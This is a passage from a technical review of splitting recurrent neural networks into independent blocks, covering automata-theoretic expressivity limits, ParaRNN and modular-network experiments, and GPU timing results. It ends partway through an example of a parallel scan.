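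Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be built as such a cascade from flip-flops and machines that each track a simple group. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory that can be set, reset or left unchanged. A group is a collection of reversible operations that includes every combination of them, and it is simple if its operations cannot be sorted into coarser classes that combine among themselves. Counting modulo 6 is not simple, because the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 can each be updated without the other. Krohn and Rhodes also proved that if the whole machine contains a simple group, one of the parts must contain it too.

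Five items have 120 permutations. A cascade that tracks them can split off one bit that records whether the number of swaps so far is even, but the 60 even permutations form a simple group, called A5. Another option is to run five separate machines, each following one item through its five positions. Each machine has only five states, but it must still respond to every permutation. It can't be divided into smaller machines, because any cascade that reproduces it must have at least one part that contains A5, and that part needs at least five states.

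*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) finds such problems in familiar settings, such as programs that swap the values of variables, stories where people trade objects, and chess games written as pairs of squares.

### Cascades of single neurons

*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) studies cascades in which each block is a single neuron, the smallest block possible. With tanh activation and a recurrent weight above 1, a neuron can act as a flip-flop. For example, a neuron that updates its state h to tanh(2h) keeps a positive state near 0.96 and a negative one near −0.96. Adding 4 inside the tanh sets the state to positive, and subtracting 4 sets it to negative.

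Cascades of positive-weight neurons can recognise every star-free regular language and no other regular language. The star-free languages are the patterns that a cascade of flip-flops can detect, such as whether an alarm has sounded since the last reset. These cascades cannot compute parity, because on a constant run of ones the state of every neuron in the cascade converges, while parity keeps alternating.

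A neuron with a negative recurrent weight can alternate the sign of its state, so cascades can do more when negative weights are allowed. But parity also requires holding the state steady when the input is 0, and Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that an ordinary tanh neuron cannot do both. A neuron that multiplies its state by the input can do both if the inputs are encoded as 1 and −1, because 1 preserves the sign of the state and −1 reverses it. The two-unit block above computes parity differently, using connections in both directions between its units.

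Allowing loops between neurons removes this limit. Knorozova and Ronca show that flip-flop neurons with unrestricted connections can implement every finite automaton, including the five-item tracker. Each neuron in such a network stores one recognisable bit, but the loops prevent any neuron from being studied alone.

*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) shows that the continuous range of tanh gives a cascade of positive-weight neurons no extra memory on tasks with an input that never affects the answer, such as "no change". For these tasks, a three-state machine can replace each neuron, so a cascade of n neurons cannot perform a task that requires more than 3^n states.

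### Linear networks with diagonal matrices

Most recent recurrent language models use linear recurrences with a diagonal matrix that may depend on the current input, and apply nonlinear processing between layers. Each unit is thus a separate block within its layer. Merrill and colleagues show that no fixed number of these layers can compose permutations of five items for sequences of every length. The same limit holds for linear layers with a dense matrix that does not change with the input.

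The state of a linear layer is a sum over past inputs, each multiplied by all the matrices applied since. If the matrices are diagonal, these products reduce to products of ordinary numbers, and if the matrix never changes, they are powers of it. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute both. The class of problems such circuits solve is called TC⁰, while composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. These layers therefore cannot compose such permutations if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes as a widely held but unproven conjecture. A single layer avoids this limit if it applies a nonlinearity at every step or uses a full matrix that depends on the input.

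Shakerinava and colleagues prove, without such a conjecture, that k layers with complex diagonal, input-dependent matrices can track a group at finite precision exactly when the group can be built from k commutative groups, as the three-item permutations were built from a sign and a counter. One layer can therefore handle only operations whose order doesn't matter. Groups that some number of layers can track are called solvable, and A5 is not one of them.

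The proof for one layer first shows that a unit is useless for tracking a group if any input makes its state shrink, grow or drift. In the remaining units, each input only rotates the state around some centre in the complex plane. If two inputs rotate it around different centres, some sequence of inputs moves the state ever further away. For example, h → −h followed by h → 2 − h adds 2 to the state, so repeating the pair eventually takes the state outside any finite range. All of a unit's rotations must therefore share a centre, so they commute.

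The eigenvalues matter even for commutative groups. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that no finite stack of linear layers can compute parity at finite precision if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. On a long run of ones, each layer's state either settles or grows until successive values are indistinguishable at that precision. A single unit can compute parity if its weight can be negative. Its state h stays the same when the input is 0 and becomes 1 − h when the input is 1.

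Counting modulo 3 is harder because real eigenvalues allow at most an alternation between two values. Grazzi and colleagues show that it requires some product of the matrices to have a complex eigenvalue, which no stack of real diagonal layers can provide. A single C-1 feature that rotates by 120° at each step has one. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for 2×2 blocks over real diagonal matrices.

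Training does not always find a split solution, even when the network can represent one. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal networks on permutations of three items, using sequences of up to 60 steps, and none worked reliably at 100 steps or beyond. A one-layer dense nonlinear network did. When they started a diagonal network close to the sign-and-counter solution, it learned the task and handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Merrill and colleagues had also found that standard linear models needed more layers as sequences grew longer, even for a solvable group.

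### Larger blocks and repeated mixing

Widening the blocks from one unit to two helps only if their matrices can do more than rotate. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) considers a linear layer whose matrices are all orthogonal and share one fixed set of eigenvectors, so in suitable coordinates it consists of separate 2×2 rotations. Such a layer can simulate any commutative group but no other, because rotations of the same plane commute. A 2×2 block that can also reflect can track the permutations of three items by itself, because they correspond to the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Two diagonal layers can also solve this task, so we can't tell from how the task divides which solution a trained network uses.

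Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that 2×2 blocks would in principle be enough even for groups that are not solvable. This is correct if the entries can be complex, but not for real 2×2 linear blocks that move among finitely many exact states. Any finite group of real 2×2 matrices consists, in suitable coordinates, of rotations and reflections of the plane, and all such groups are solvable. Stacking the blocks doesn't help, because one of them would have to contain A5. Real 3×3 blocks are large enough, because the 60 rotations that carry a regular icosahedron onto itself form a copy of A5.

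*Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) gives a more general positive result for networks whose block-diagonal matrices depend linearly on the input. These networks have a universal approximation property if their largest block grows without limit as the hidden state grows. The theorem therefore does not show that adding more blocks of a fixed size is enough. *Yggdrasil* (2026) keeps the layers simple and relies on the cascade instead. Each layer selects one matrix from a stored bank based on the layer below, and a stack of such layers can reproduce every finite automaton.

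Grazzi and colleagues also use a cascade to cover all finite automata, with matrices that are products of simple reflections and contractions. Their construction may need up to 2^q layers for an automaton with q states, so splitting a machine into simple parts can produce a description much larger than the machine.

Another approach reaches a dense linear recurrence by running a diagonal one repeatedly. Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, process the whole sequence with a diagonal network, mix the resulting states across units, feed the mixture back as an extra input and run the network again. Without external input, the passes settle on states that satisfy

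h_t = Λh_{t-1} + (I − Q)h_t, or equivalently h_t = Q⁻¹Λh_{t-1}

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix, Q determines the mixing and I is the identity matrix. The effective recurrent matrix Q⁻¹Λ is dense. Movahedi and colleagues prove that, for matrices that do not depend on the input, a suitably scaled version converges if Λ and I − Q both shrink every vector.

For example, let Λ have 0.3 on its diagonal and let I − Q have 0.5 off the diagonal and zeros on it. The effective matrix then has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). If the previous state has settled at (1, 0), successive passes give (0.3, 0), (0.3, 0.15), (0.375, 0.15) and (0.375, 0.1875), approaching (0.4, 0.2). The units are independent in the first pass and influence each other only from the second pass on.

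Movahedi and colleagues trained such networks to track A5 on sequences of 16 steps. The networks could handle longer sequences as the maximum number of passes increased from 2 to 16. The units run separately within a pass, but the computation depends on the mixing between passes, so the finished network has no independent parts.

### Fixed and unlimited lengths

These results rest on different assumptions, and changing the assumed precision alone can change what a block can compute. A single linear unit that adds up its inputs can compute parity without a negative eigenvalue if its precision is unlimited, because the output layer can check whether the total is odd. At finite precision, the total eventually becomes too large to store. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) analyses one type of diagonal network under several kinds of arithmetic and finds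 a different set of solvable tasks for each.

| Result | Recurrence | Precision | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Nonlinear blocks | Unlimited | Many, increasing with T |
| Knorozova and Ronca, star-free limit | Nonlinear single neurons | Unlimited | Any finite cascade |
| Merrill and colleagues, limit on permutations | Linear, diagonal or unchanging | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Any fixed number |
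| Grazzi and colleagues, parity and counting | Linear | Finite | Any fixed number |
| Shakerinava and colleagues, solvable groups | Linear, complex diagonal | Finite | Exactly k |
| *Structured Linear CDEs*, growing blocks | Linear, block-diagonal | Unlimited | One |
| Movahedi and colleagues, fixed points | Linear, diagonal within each pass | Unlimited | One, run repeatedly |

Theorem 3 is consistent with the limits because it allows a different network for each input length. For ten bits, the function (1 − cos(π(x_1 + … + x_10)))/2 is smooth and equals the parity whenever every input is 0 or 1, so Theorem 3 guarantees that some stack of small blocks approximates it. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of five-item permutations, because a smooth function can match every entry in a finite table.

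However, the depth in Theorem 3 includes a term of 6·d_in·T, so the stack has more layers than there are time steps, and a longer sequence needs a larger network. The stack can spread the work over its layers instead of carrying an indivisible state from one step to the next. Merrill and colleagues explain a similar apparent conflict in the same way, since an earlier proof that linear layers can simulate any recurrent network assumed unlimited depth.

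The limits on linear recurrences also do not apply directly to Cai and colleagues' ParaRNN, because its blocks are nonlinear. None of the theorems in the table establishes what a fixed number of layers of two-unit ReLU blocks can compute on inputs of unlimited length. The parity block shows only that they can recognise a language that is not star-free.

The negative half of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem limits how far any method can split a dense network. Suppose such a network tracks the position of one item among five without error at every length. Every way of dividing the finite-state machine it implements into a cascade will leave at least one part that has five or more states and contains A5. If an analyst failed to find smaller independent parts, the reason would be the task rather than a weak method.

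This conclusion holds only if the network is correct at every sequence length. A network that is reliable only up to its training length may have learned a shortcut that divides into smaller parts. Testing it on much longer sequences can help distinguish the two cases, because a shortcut is likely to fail on them.

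## Experiments on networks trained as separate blocks

The theorems do not show whether training finds good solutions made of small blocks. Researchers have trained such networks to test whether they predict as accurately as dense ones and whether each block takes on its own function. There is much more evidence on accuracy than on function.

### How ParaRNN is built

The ParaRNN of Cai and colleagues divides a layer of d units into K small recurrent networks of d_s units each. Every small network receives the whole input x_t, but only its own previous state. An aggregation matrix W_f then combines the states into the layer's output:

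h_t^(k) = σ(W_h^(k) h_{t-1}^(k) + W_x^(k) x_t + b^(k))

output_t = W_f^(1) h_t^(1) + … + W_f^(K) h_t^(K)

Here W_f^(k) consists of the columns of W_f that multiply the state of block k. The output is an exact sum of K contributions, one from each block. It is not fed back into the recurrence, so no block in the layer influences another.

By default, Cai and colleagues set d_s to 2. A layer of 128 units then has 64 blocks and 256 recurrent weights instead of 16,384. But a linear W_f adds 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, so the total of 16,640 is slightly higher than for a dense layer without aggregation. The extra weights act within a single time step and don't complicate the dynamics, but they make it harder to trace an output to particular blocks, because each output number generally depends on all 64. If a linear output layer follows, the two matrices multiply into one, and W_f adds nothing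 to what the network can represent, although it may change how training proceeds.

The sum is also less informative in the networks that Cai and colleagues used for most of their experiments. These networks have two or more layers, and each block in the second layer takes the states of all the blocks in the first as input. Two layers of width 128 have 512 recurrent weights and 16,384 weights between them. The output is still a sum over the second layer's blocks, but each contribution depends on the entire first layer. For forecasting, a small feedforward network replaces the linear W_f. Its nonlinearity acts on the total, so the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions.

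### Imitating a dense network

To test how much small blocks reduce accuracy, Cai and colleagues generated data from a dense tanh network of 128 units. They produced 50,000 sequences of 128 steps, each with a noisy ten-number target computed from the network's final state. They then trained single ParaRNN layers of width 128 on these data, with block sizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and repeated the experiment 25 times. The average test error fell sharply between block sizes 1 and 2 and hardly changed after that. Noise with five times the variance gave the same pattern.

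Cai and colleagues conclude that blocks of two can mostly recover the dense network's dynamics, and they attribute the failure of single units to the missing periodic patterns. The standard deviation of the error across repetitions was 101 for single units, compared with 1.5 for blocks of two and 0.3 for the dense network. Some single-unit runs therefore failed badly, and a few such failures could have raised the average error even if typical runs did well. Median errors would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

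A more serious problem is that the data may have been nearly impossible to learn. Cai and colleagues drew every weight of the generating network from a standard normal distribution, so the total input to a typical unit has a standard deviation of about 11, far into the flat part of tanh. A standard estimate for large random networks implies that a tiny difference between two states still grows by a factor of about 2.5 per step, because the few units with inputs near zero amplify it strongly. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to about 1 in ten steps. The final state would then depend so irregularly on the inputs that even a dense network could learn little about it. In that case, similar errors for block sizes from 2 to 128 would not show that small blocks reproduce dense dynamics. Comparing these errors with the error of a constant prediction would show how much the models had learned.

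Cai and colleagues also justify blocks of two by counting recurrence features in trained dense networks. On an image task, plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs soon had almost only R-1 and C-1 features, even when their initial matrices contained R-4 and C-2 features. But a further simulation shows that such counts are weak evidence. A dense network was trained on the output of a network that had only R-4 and C-2 features. Its recurrent matrix moved towards the true matrix, but its features still shifted to low orders. This is expected from the earlier R-4 example, because tiny errors in the weights break up high-order features.

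### Benchmark results

The benchmarks provide better evidence because the tasks are learnable and dense networks have been tested on them before. All the block versions use d_s = 2. Cai and colleagues made every recurrent matrix in the LSTMs and GRUs block-diagonal.

In permuted MNIST, the network receives the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and then classifies the digit. In pixel CIFAR-10, it receives the 1,024 colour pixels of a photograph one at a time, in their usual order, and classifies the photograph as one of ten kinds of object. The noise-padded version supplies a photograph row by row in 32 steps, followed by 968 steps of noise. EigenWorms contains 259 recordings of moving worms, each 17,984 steps long, and the task is to tell normal worms from four kinds of mutant. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the dense network and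 then for the blocks.

| Task | Plain network | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 90.31 / 93.93 | 94.20 / 94.10 | 94.44 / 94.67 |
| Pixel CIFAR-10 | 31.80 / 36.37 | 66.35 / 66.40 | 70.61 / 70.06 |
| Noise-padded CIFAR-10 | not tested | 56.71 / 57.07 | 52.90 / 53.40 |
| EigenWorms | 43.33 / 43.59 | 42.82 / 43.59 | 42.82 / 43.33 |

ParaRNN clearly beats the dense plain network on the first two tasks. For LSTMs and GRUs, the block and dense versions differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. The gain on pixel CIFAR-10 is over a weak baseline, since both versions of the LSTM score about 30 points higher than ParaRNN. The EigenWorms figures are averages over ten runs and are consistent with a test set of 39 recordings. If that is the size of the test set, ParaRNN classified one more recording correctly than the dense network out of 390 attempts.

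Cai and colleagues also split the recurrent attention in a block-recurrent transformer, which carries a set of state vectors along the sequence. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points on each of the three image tasks and rose from 58.40 to 60.97 per cent on EigenWorms.

In the forecasting experiments, the networks predicted the oil temperature of electricity transformers in three datasets and a humidity-related temperature in a weather dataset. Four forecast horizons and two error measures per dataset make 32 comparisons. ParaRNN beat the plain network in 25, lost in 5 and tied in 2. Counting the ties as wins for both sides gives 27 to 7. The comparisons are not independent, because both error measures score the same forecasts and the horizons share the same data. On one transformer dataset, with a horizon of 168 hours, ParaRNN reduced the mean squared error from 4.60 to 3.33. On the weather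 data, where four of the five losses occurred, no error differed by more than 0.005. Block LSTMs and GRUs won by counts similar to ParaRNN's 27 to 7, with 26 to 7 and 26 to 8.

Another test, the adding problem, requires a network to remember two marked numbers in a long sequence and output their sum. On sequences of 500 steps, the dense LSTM failed to learn the task in two of ten runs, while the block version quickly approached zero error in those cases. Block LSTMs needed fewer training iterations than dense ones, but block GRUs needed more.

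Small blocks may have helped the plain network because they are easier to train, as Cai and colleagues suggest. The aggregation layer is another possible cause, but neither the paper nor its supplement makes clear whether the dense baselines had the same layer. The description of the forecasting models could apply to both the block and dense versions. For the image tasks, Cai and colleagues write that "the additional aggregation step may further aid learning", which suggests that the baselines lacked it. A nonlinear aggregation layer could account for some or all of the 3.6-point gain on permuted MNIST. The obvious control would be a dense network with the same layer. A ParaRNN with d_s = 1 would be another, but Cai and colleagues tried that only in the simulation.

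The results for LSTMs and GRUs depend less on this question, since the claim there is only that the blocks perform about as well as dense networks. Removing about 94 per cent of the recurrent weights on EigenWorms, where the layers had 32 units, and more than 98 per cent on the other tasks reduced accuracy very little. Dense recurrence is therefore often unnecessary for this level of performance. But this doesn't mean that a trained dense network contains 64 separate pairs, because training the two designs from scratch can produce different solutions.

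Cai and colleagues call ParaRNN interpretable because of its structure, but they did not test whether people understand it better. Such a test might involve showing people the blocks' weights and asking them to predict how the output changes when an input changes. They also did not test whether any block has a recognisable role, for instance by ablating blocks one at a time or checking whether similar blocks reappear when training starts from different random weights. The blocks' contributions can sum exactly to the output without each one meaning much alone. For example, one block could add 5 to an output on every input while another subtracts 4.9.

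### Single units and competing modules

Networks of separate blocks are older than ParaRNN. *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2018) uses the smallest possible blocks, in which each unit remembers only its own past:

h_t = σ(W x_t + u ⊙ h_{t-1} + b)

The vector u holds one recurrent weight per unit, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Within a layer, one can study each unit separately given its input. Stacking layers combines the units, since each unit in the next layer receives the outputs of all the units below.

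According to *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2019), a traditional recurrent network with linear activation is a special case of a two-layer IndRNN. Using the coordinate change from the linear case, the first layer can run the separate patterns, and the second, with its recurrent weights set to zero, can convert them back into the original units. With real weights, this works only if the dense matrix has real eigenvalues, because stacking real diagonal layers does not produce complex ones.

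Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, used larger modules, each an LSTM or GRU with its own weights, and allowed limited communication between them. They reasoned that many processes in the world, such as two moving balls, evolve separately most of the time and interact only occasionally. To keep such processes apart, a dense network would have to learn to set many of its weights to exactly zero, or nine tenths of them if there were ten independent processes.

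At each time step, the modules compete for the input. Each module uses its current state to divide its attention between the real input and an empty input made of zeros. A fixed number of modules, those that give the empty input the least attention, become active. They read the input and update their states with their own weights, while the other modules keep their states unchanged. The active modules then use attention to read from all the modules, including inactive ones, and add what they read to their own states.

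Goyal and colleagues report that different modules became active for different temporal patterns, and that the networks generalised better when some of those patterns changed after training. This is evidence that the modules specialised, but they are not separate networks. They communicate at every step, and the sources and strengths of that communication depend on the current states. To run one module alone, an analyst would have to supply what it reads from the others. Goyal and colleagues also use "independent" in a different sense from those introduced earlier, to mean that knowing how one mechanism works reveals nothing about how another works, even if the variables the two control are correlated.

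*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also uses competition, sending each input to only a few groups of neurons, but in standard networks that are not specifically recurrent. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline, and the groups' activity became correlated with particular classes of input. By contrast, forcing the weights to cluster within modules reduced accuracy and did not produce specialised modules.

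### Stable parts with trained connections

Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, wanted to know when a network of interacting modules inherits a property of its parts. The property is contraction, which means that two runs with the same input but different starting states converge exponentially fast. Connecting two stable systems can produce an unstable one, even if both are linear. Kozachkov and colleagues therefore restricted the connections. In their model, the state x_i of module i changes over continuous time according to

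τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + W_i φ(x_i) + Σ_j L_ij x_j + u_i

Here φ is the activation function, u_i is the input, τ sets the speed, and L_ij holds the connections from module j to module i. In the simplest case, the rule is L_ij = −L_jiᵀ, so every connection has a return connection of equal strength and opposite sign.

To see why this works, take two modules and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between two runs in each. The connections change half the total squared difference at a rate proportional to

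δ₁ᵀL₁₂δ₂ + δ₂ᵀL₂₁δ₁

If L₂₁ = −L₁₂ᵀ, the two terms cancel. The connections can then move a difference from one module to the other but can't increase the total, so the whole network contracts if both modules do.

In the most accurate version, Kozachkov and colleagues generated sparse random modules and kept those that passed a stability test. They left the modules' internal weights fixed and trained only the input and output layers and the connections between modules. With 16 modules of 32 units, the best run reached 96.94 per cent accuracy on permuted MNIST and 65.72 per cent on pixel CIFAR-10. On permuted MNIST, accuracy was 37.1 per cent with one module and 89.1 per cent with two, and it levelled off at about 97 per cent as more were added. Dropping the restriction on connections in a 24-module network reduced accuracy from 96.7 to 47.0 per cent.

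In these networks, what the modules learn to do together depends on connections that ParaRNN leaves out. The modules can be used to prove one property of the whole network, but a module's own weights do not predict how it behaves within that network. Contraction also limits memory, because two runs with different early inputs become indistinguishable after receiving the same later inputs for long enough. A contracting network therefore cannot reliably store even one bit indefinitely.

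In *Towards Adaptive and Stable Compositional Assemblies of Recurrent Neural Network Modules*, a 2025 follow-up, De Caro, Ceni and colleagues also trained the modules' internal weights. They gave each module a diagonal recurrent matrix with entries between −1 and 1 to keep it stable throughout training. They used 16 modules of 32 units and connected either 5 or 20 of the 120 possible pairs of modules. On permuted MNIST, the best trainable version reached 85.1 per cent accuracy with 5 connected pairs and 89.6 per cent with 20, compared with 80.2 and 85.9 per cent for the best fixed version. On digits in normal pixel order, the best trainable version was more accurate than the best fixed one with 5 pairs but less accurate with 20, at 88.9 per cent compared with 90.0.

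A diagonal module has no connections between its units, so it cannot oscillate on its own. Two linear units in different modules can oscillate together if the weight from one to the other is ℓ and the weight back is −ℓ. With equal self-weights a, their matrix has rows (a, ℓ) and (−ℓ, a), which is a C-1 pattern with eigenvalues a ± iℓ. The oscillating part then spans two modules, so it is a more natural unit of analysis than either module as designed.

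De Caro and colleagues also cite an earlier result of 71.6 per cent for a plain dense network on permuted MNIST. Cai and colleagues' dense baseline scored 90.3 per cent on the same task. Differences in network size and training can evidently change scores by far more than the 3.6 points that separated ParaRNN from its baseline.

### Do separately wired modules take on separate functions?

Béna and Goodman tested this directly in the experiment described earlier, in which two recurrent modules each received their own handwritten digit. The modules specialised clearly only when almost no connections between them remained, but other conditions in the design also matter. The network must report one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise, so each module needs to send the other only the parity of its own digit. In the basic arrangement, each module has its own output,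 and the network's answer is taken from the module with the largest output value.

Béna and Goodman varied the proportion p of possible connections between the modules. They also computed a standard modularity score Q, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. For two equal modules,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q ranges from 0 when every connection is present to 0.5 when none is. With a ninth of the connections present, Q is 0.4, which researchers would normally consider very modular.

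The three measures of specialisation each ask how strongly a module is tied to each digit:

- Probing freezes the trained network and trains a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's state.
- Ablation trains a classifier on both modules' states, then masks one module and measures how much accuracy falls for each digit.
- The correlation measure keeps one digit fixed, varies the other, and checks how similar the module's states remain.

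Béna and Goodman rescale each result so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two modules' values. Suppose probing reads the first digit from one module with 95 per cent accuracy and the second digit with 50 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44, so the module's specialisation is 0.5. If the other module mirrors it, with a specialisation of −0.5, the network's specialisation is 0.5. The network would score 1 only if probing read each module's own digit perfectly and the other digit at chance.

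A classifier may be able to read a digit from a module's state even if the module did not compute it. In the 2021 version of the study, Béna and Goodman found that a classifier given a module's full state did very well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the state still contained so much of the image. They therefore passed each module's output through five units before reading it. They also searched for the 5 per cent of the trained network's weights that best recognised one digit, and counted how many were in each module.

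With 100 units per module, the five-unit and correlation measures began to rise only when p fell below 0.01. This corresponds to fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction, although the task needs only one bit. The weight-search measure rose earlier but stayed low until p was about 0.11. The 2025 experiments, with 25 units per module, gave similar results. Because such different measures agree, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

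Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the architecture, and found several other conditions that weaken specialisation:

- **Related inputs.** If the two digits are often the same, knowing one already says much about the other, and the modules specialise less. Letters drawn from a separate set for each module produced stronger specialisation.
- **Shared input.** If both modules see both digits, specialisation is much weaker and depends mainly on module size. It appears when a module becomes too small to recognise both digits alone.
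- **Spare capacity.** More units or connections generally reduce specialisation, because a module has less reason to leave part of the work to the other.
- **Competing outputs.** When each module has its own output, one often ends up making all the decisions, which requires it to know both digits. A shared output layer produced more specialisation, as did a narrow bottleneck before the output.

When the outputs compete, the modules divide the work, with one making the decision and the other providing context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures miss this division because they detect only a split in which each module handles one digit.

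Specialisation also changed within a single run. In networks with many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. It then stayed level if the images were constant, but kept falling if their noise changed, since each new step brought information worth exchanging. When the digits appeared at different times, both modules first specialised in whichever digit was visible. A label such as "the module for the first digit" may therefore be accurate only at some time steps.

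ParaRNN resembles the shared-input arrangement with no connections between modules and a common output layer. Its two-unit blocks are also too small to do much alone, and modules with this limitation specialised more in Béna and Goodman's experiments. But their networks had two modules and a task with two obvious subtasks. A network with 64 blocks and a task such as weather forecasting may divide the work in a way that matches no category a person would recognise. In stacked networks, information can also spread through the dense connections between layers.

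### Separating functions without separating the wiring

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) ran a related test in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*. They left the recurrent network dense, divided its units into two equal groups, and penalised any information the groups shared during training. In one task, the network had to store two bits, each switched on or off by its own input pulses. This task is even easier to divide than the digit task because neither bit affects the other.

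To estimate the shared information, a second network learned to distinguish real pairs of group states, taken at the same moment, from randomly shuffled pairs. If the groups are statistically independent, real and shuffled pairs are indistinguishable. Training alternated between 20 updates to improve this estimate and one update to improve the main network's task performance while reducing the estimated information.

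All 20 networks trained with the penalty learned the task, and so did all 20 trained without it. Tomoda and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how far each group's activity followed only one of the two outputs. The average was 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The ordinary dense networks therefore did not divide the two bits between the two groups, although the task allowed it. The standard deviation with the penalty was 0.32, so the separation varied considerably between runs.

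The penalty also strengthened each group's connections to its own input and output, but the recurrent weights became only moderately modular. During training, the groups' activity separated before their weights did. Groups can thus develop fairly distinct functions while many connections between them remain, whereas Béna and Goodman's modules had few connections between them but overlapping functions.

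Despite their low score, the networks trained without the penalty could still have separate parts other than the two groups of units that Tomoda and colleagues chose before training. Most units in these networks responded to both bits. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that such mixed units are compatible with modules that lie along directions combining the activity of different units, rather than in separate groups of units, and tests candidate modules by ablation.

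## Measurements of speed when parts run in parallel

Separate parts can make a network faster as well as easier to analyse. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can carry out thousands of calculations at once if none depends on another's result. In a dense recurrent network, each step depends on the whole of the previous state. Splitting the units into blocks reduces the computation within each step. Other methods compute all the time steps together, and these need much less computation when the units are separate.

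### Blocks run side by side

Theorem 2 in Cai and colleagues compares the time that dense and block-diagonal layers need for a forward pass. With T steps, d units and d_in input numbers per step, the time grows in proportion to

Dense: T·d² + T·d·d_in

Blocks: T·d_max² + T·d_max·d_in + d²

Here d_max is the size of the largest block. Only this block matters, because the others run at the same time and finish no later. The last term is the computation needed to apply the aggregation matrix. It has no factor of T because a computer can combine the blocks' states for all time steps at once, after the recurrence has finished.

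For 128 steps, 128 units grouped in pairs and one input number per step, the formulas give about 17,000 operations instead of 2.1 million, and all but 768 of these are for aggregation. But each block still has to make its updates one after another, which means 17,984 sequential updates per block on the worm recordings.

For the backward pass used in training, the theorem gives T²·d³ for the dense layer and T²·d_max³ + d·d_max³ for the blocks. These figures are less useful because they measure the computation needed for the full derivative of the final state with respect to the recurrent weights. Ordinary training never computes that derivative and instead passes a single list of gradients back through the steps, so its computation grows like that of the forward pass.

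Cai and colleagues also timed a layer of 128 units on 128-step sequences, averaging over 100 forward and backward passes on a V100 GPU. As the block size increased from 1 to 128, the time grew linearly, rather than with the square of the block size as in the theorem. They explain that the GPU also processes the rows of a matrix in parallel. A block of d_s units has d_s rows of d_s weights each. If all the rows run at once, the time depends on the length of one row, so it grows in proportion to d_s.

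By the same reasoning, the theorem overstates the advantage of small blocks, because it assumes that the blocks run in parallel but the rows within each block run one after another. Splitting a dense layer of 128 units into pairs reduces d_max² by a factor of 4,096 but the row length by a factor of only 64. Fixed overhead at each step, such as starting the calculation and fetching the data, reduces the advantage further.

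### Fitting blocks to the hardware

*FlashRNN*, by Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024), is a set of GPU programs designed to reduce these fixed costs. A GPU has a large main memory and much smaller on-chip memories, which on an H100 transfer data about 11 times as fast. A simple program reloads the recurrent matrices from main memory at every time step, whereas FlashRNN's "fused" program loads them once and keeps them on the chip for the whole sequence.

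Small blocks fit into fast memory more easily. An LSTM with 768 units has about 2.36 million recurrent weights in its four matrices. Dividing the units into 12 blocks of 64, which Pöppel and colleagues call heads, reduces the total to 196,608. Each block's weights take up 32 kilobytes, an eighth of the fastest memory on one of the H100's 132 processors. The dense version has to spread its matrices over many processors, which must exchange results after every step.

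Pöppel and colleagues measured the effect on language models with about 165 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They replaced the attention layers of a transformer with LSTM layers or with sLSTM layers, a newer variant from the xLSTM family that uses exponential gates. The table gives training time in hours, followed by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

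| Layer and program | Dense | 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fused | 9.9 / 22.1 | 5.9 / 22.2 |
| LSTM, reloading at every step | 10.8 / 21.9 | 9.6 / 22.1 |
| sLSTM, fused | 10.1 / 21.3 | 6.8 / 21.7 |
| LSTM, Nvidia's cuDNN library | 4.5 / 25.8 | not available |

With the fused program, splitting the LSTM into blocks reduced its training time by 40 per cent and hardly changed its perplexity. With the program that reloads the weights, the same split saved only 11 per cent. Nvidia's program for dense LSTMs was faster than any of the block versions, but the model trained with it had a worse perplexity, which Pöppel and colleagues could not explain. The quality of the program therefore affected speed at least as much as the split did.

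An ordinary transformer took 2.9 hours to train and reached a perplexity of 17.9. Pöppel and colleagues describe the block networks as roughly 25 per cent slower than attention, but in their table the fastest of them took twice as long.

### All time steps at once

Linear recurrences don't have to be computed in order. If a single unit follows h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t, starts at 0 and receives the inputs 8, 4, 2 and 6, computing its states step by step gives 8, 8, 6 and 9.

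A parallel scan gets the same states in two rounds. It treats each step as a rule, "multiply by a, then add b", written (a, b). Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) is the same as applying (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). The first round combines each rule with the one before it, and the second combines each result with the one two places earlier.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
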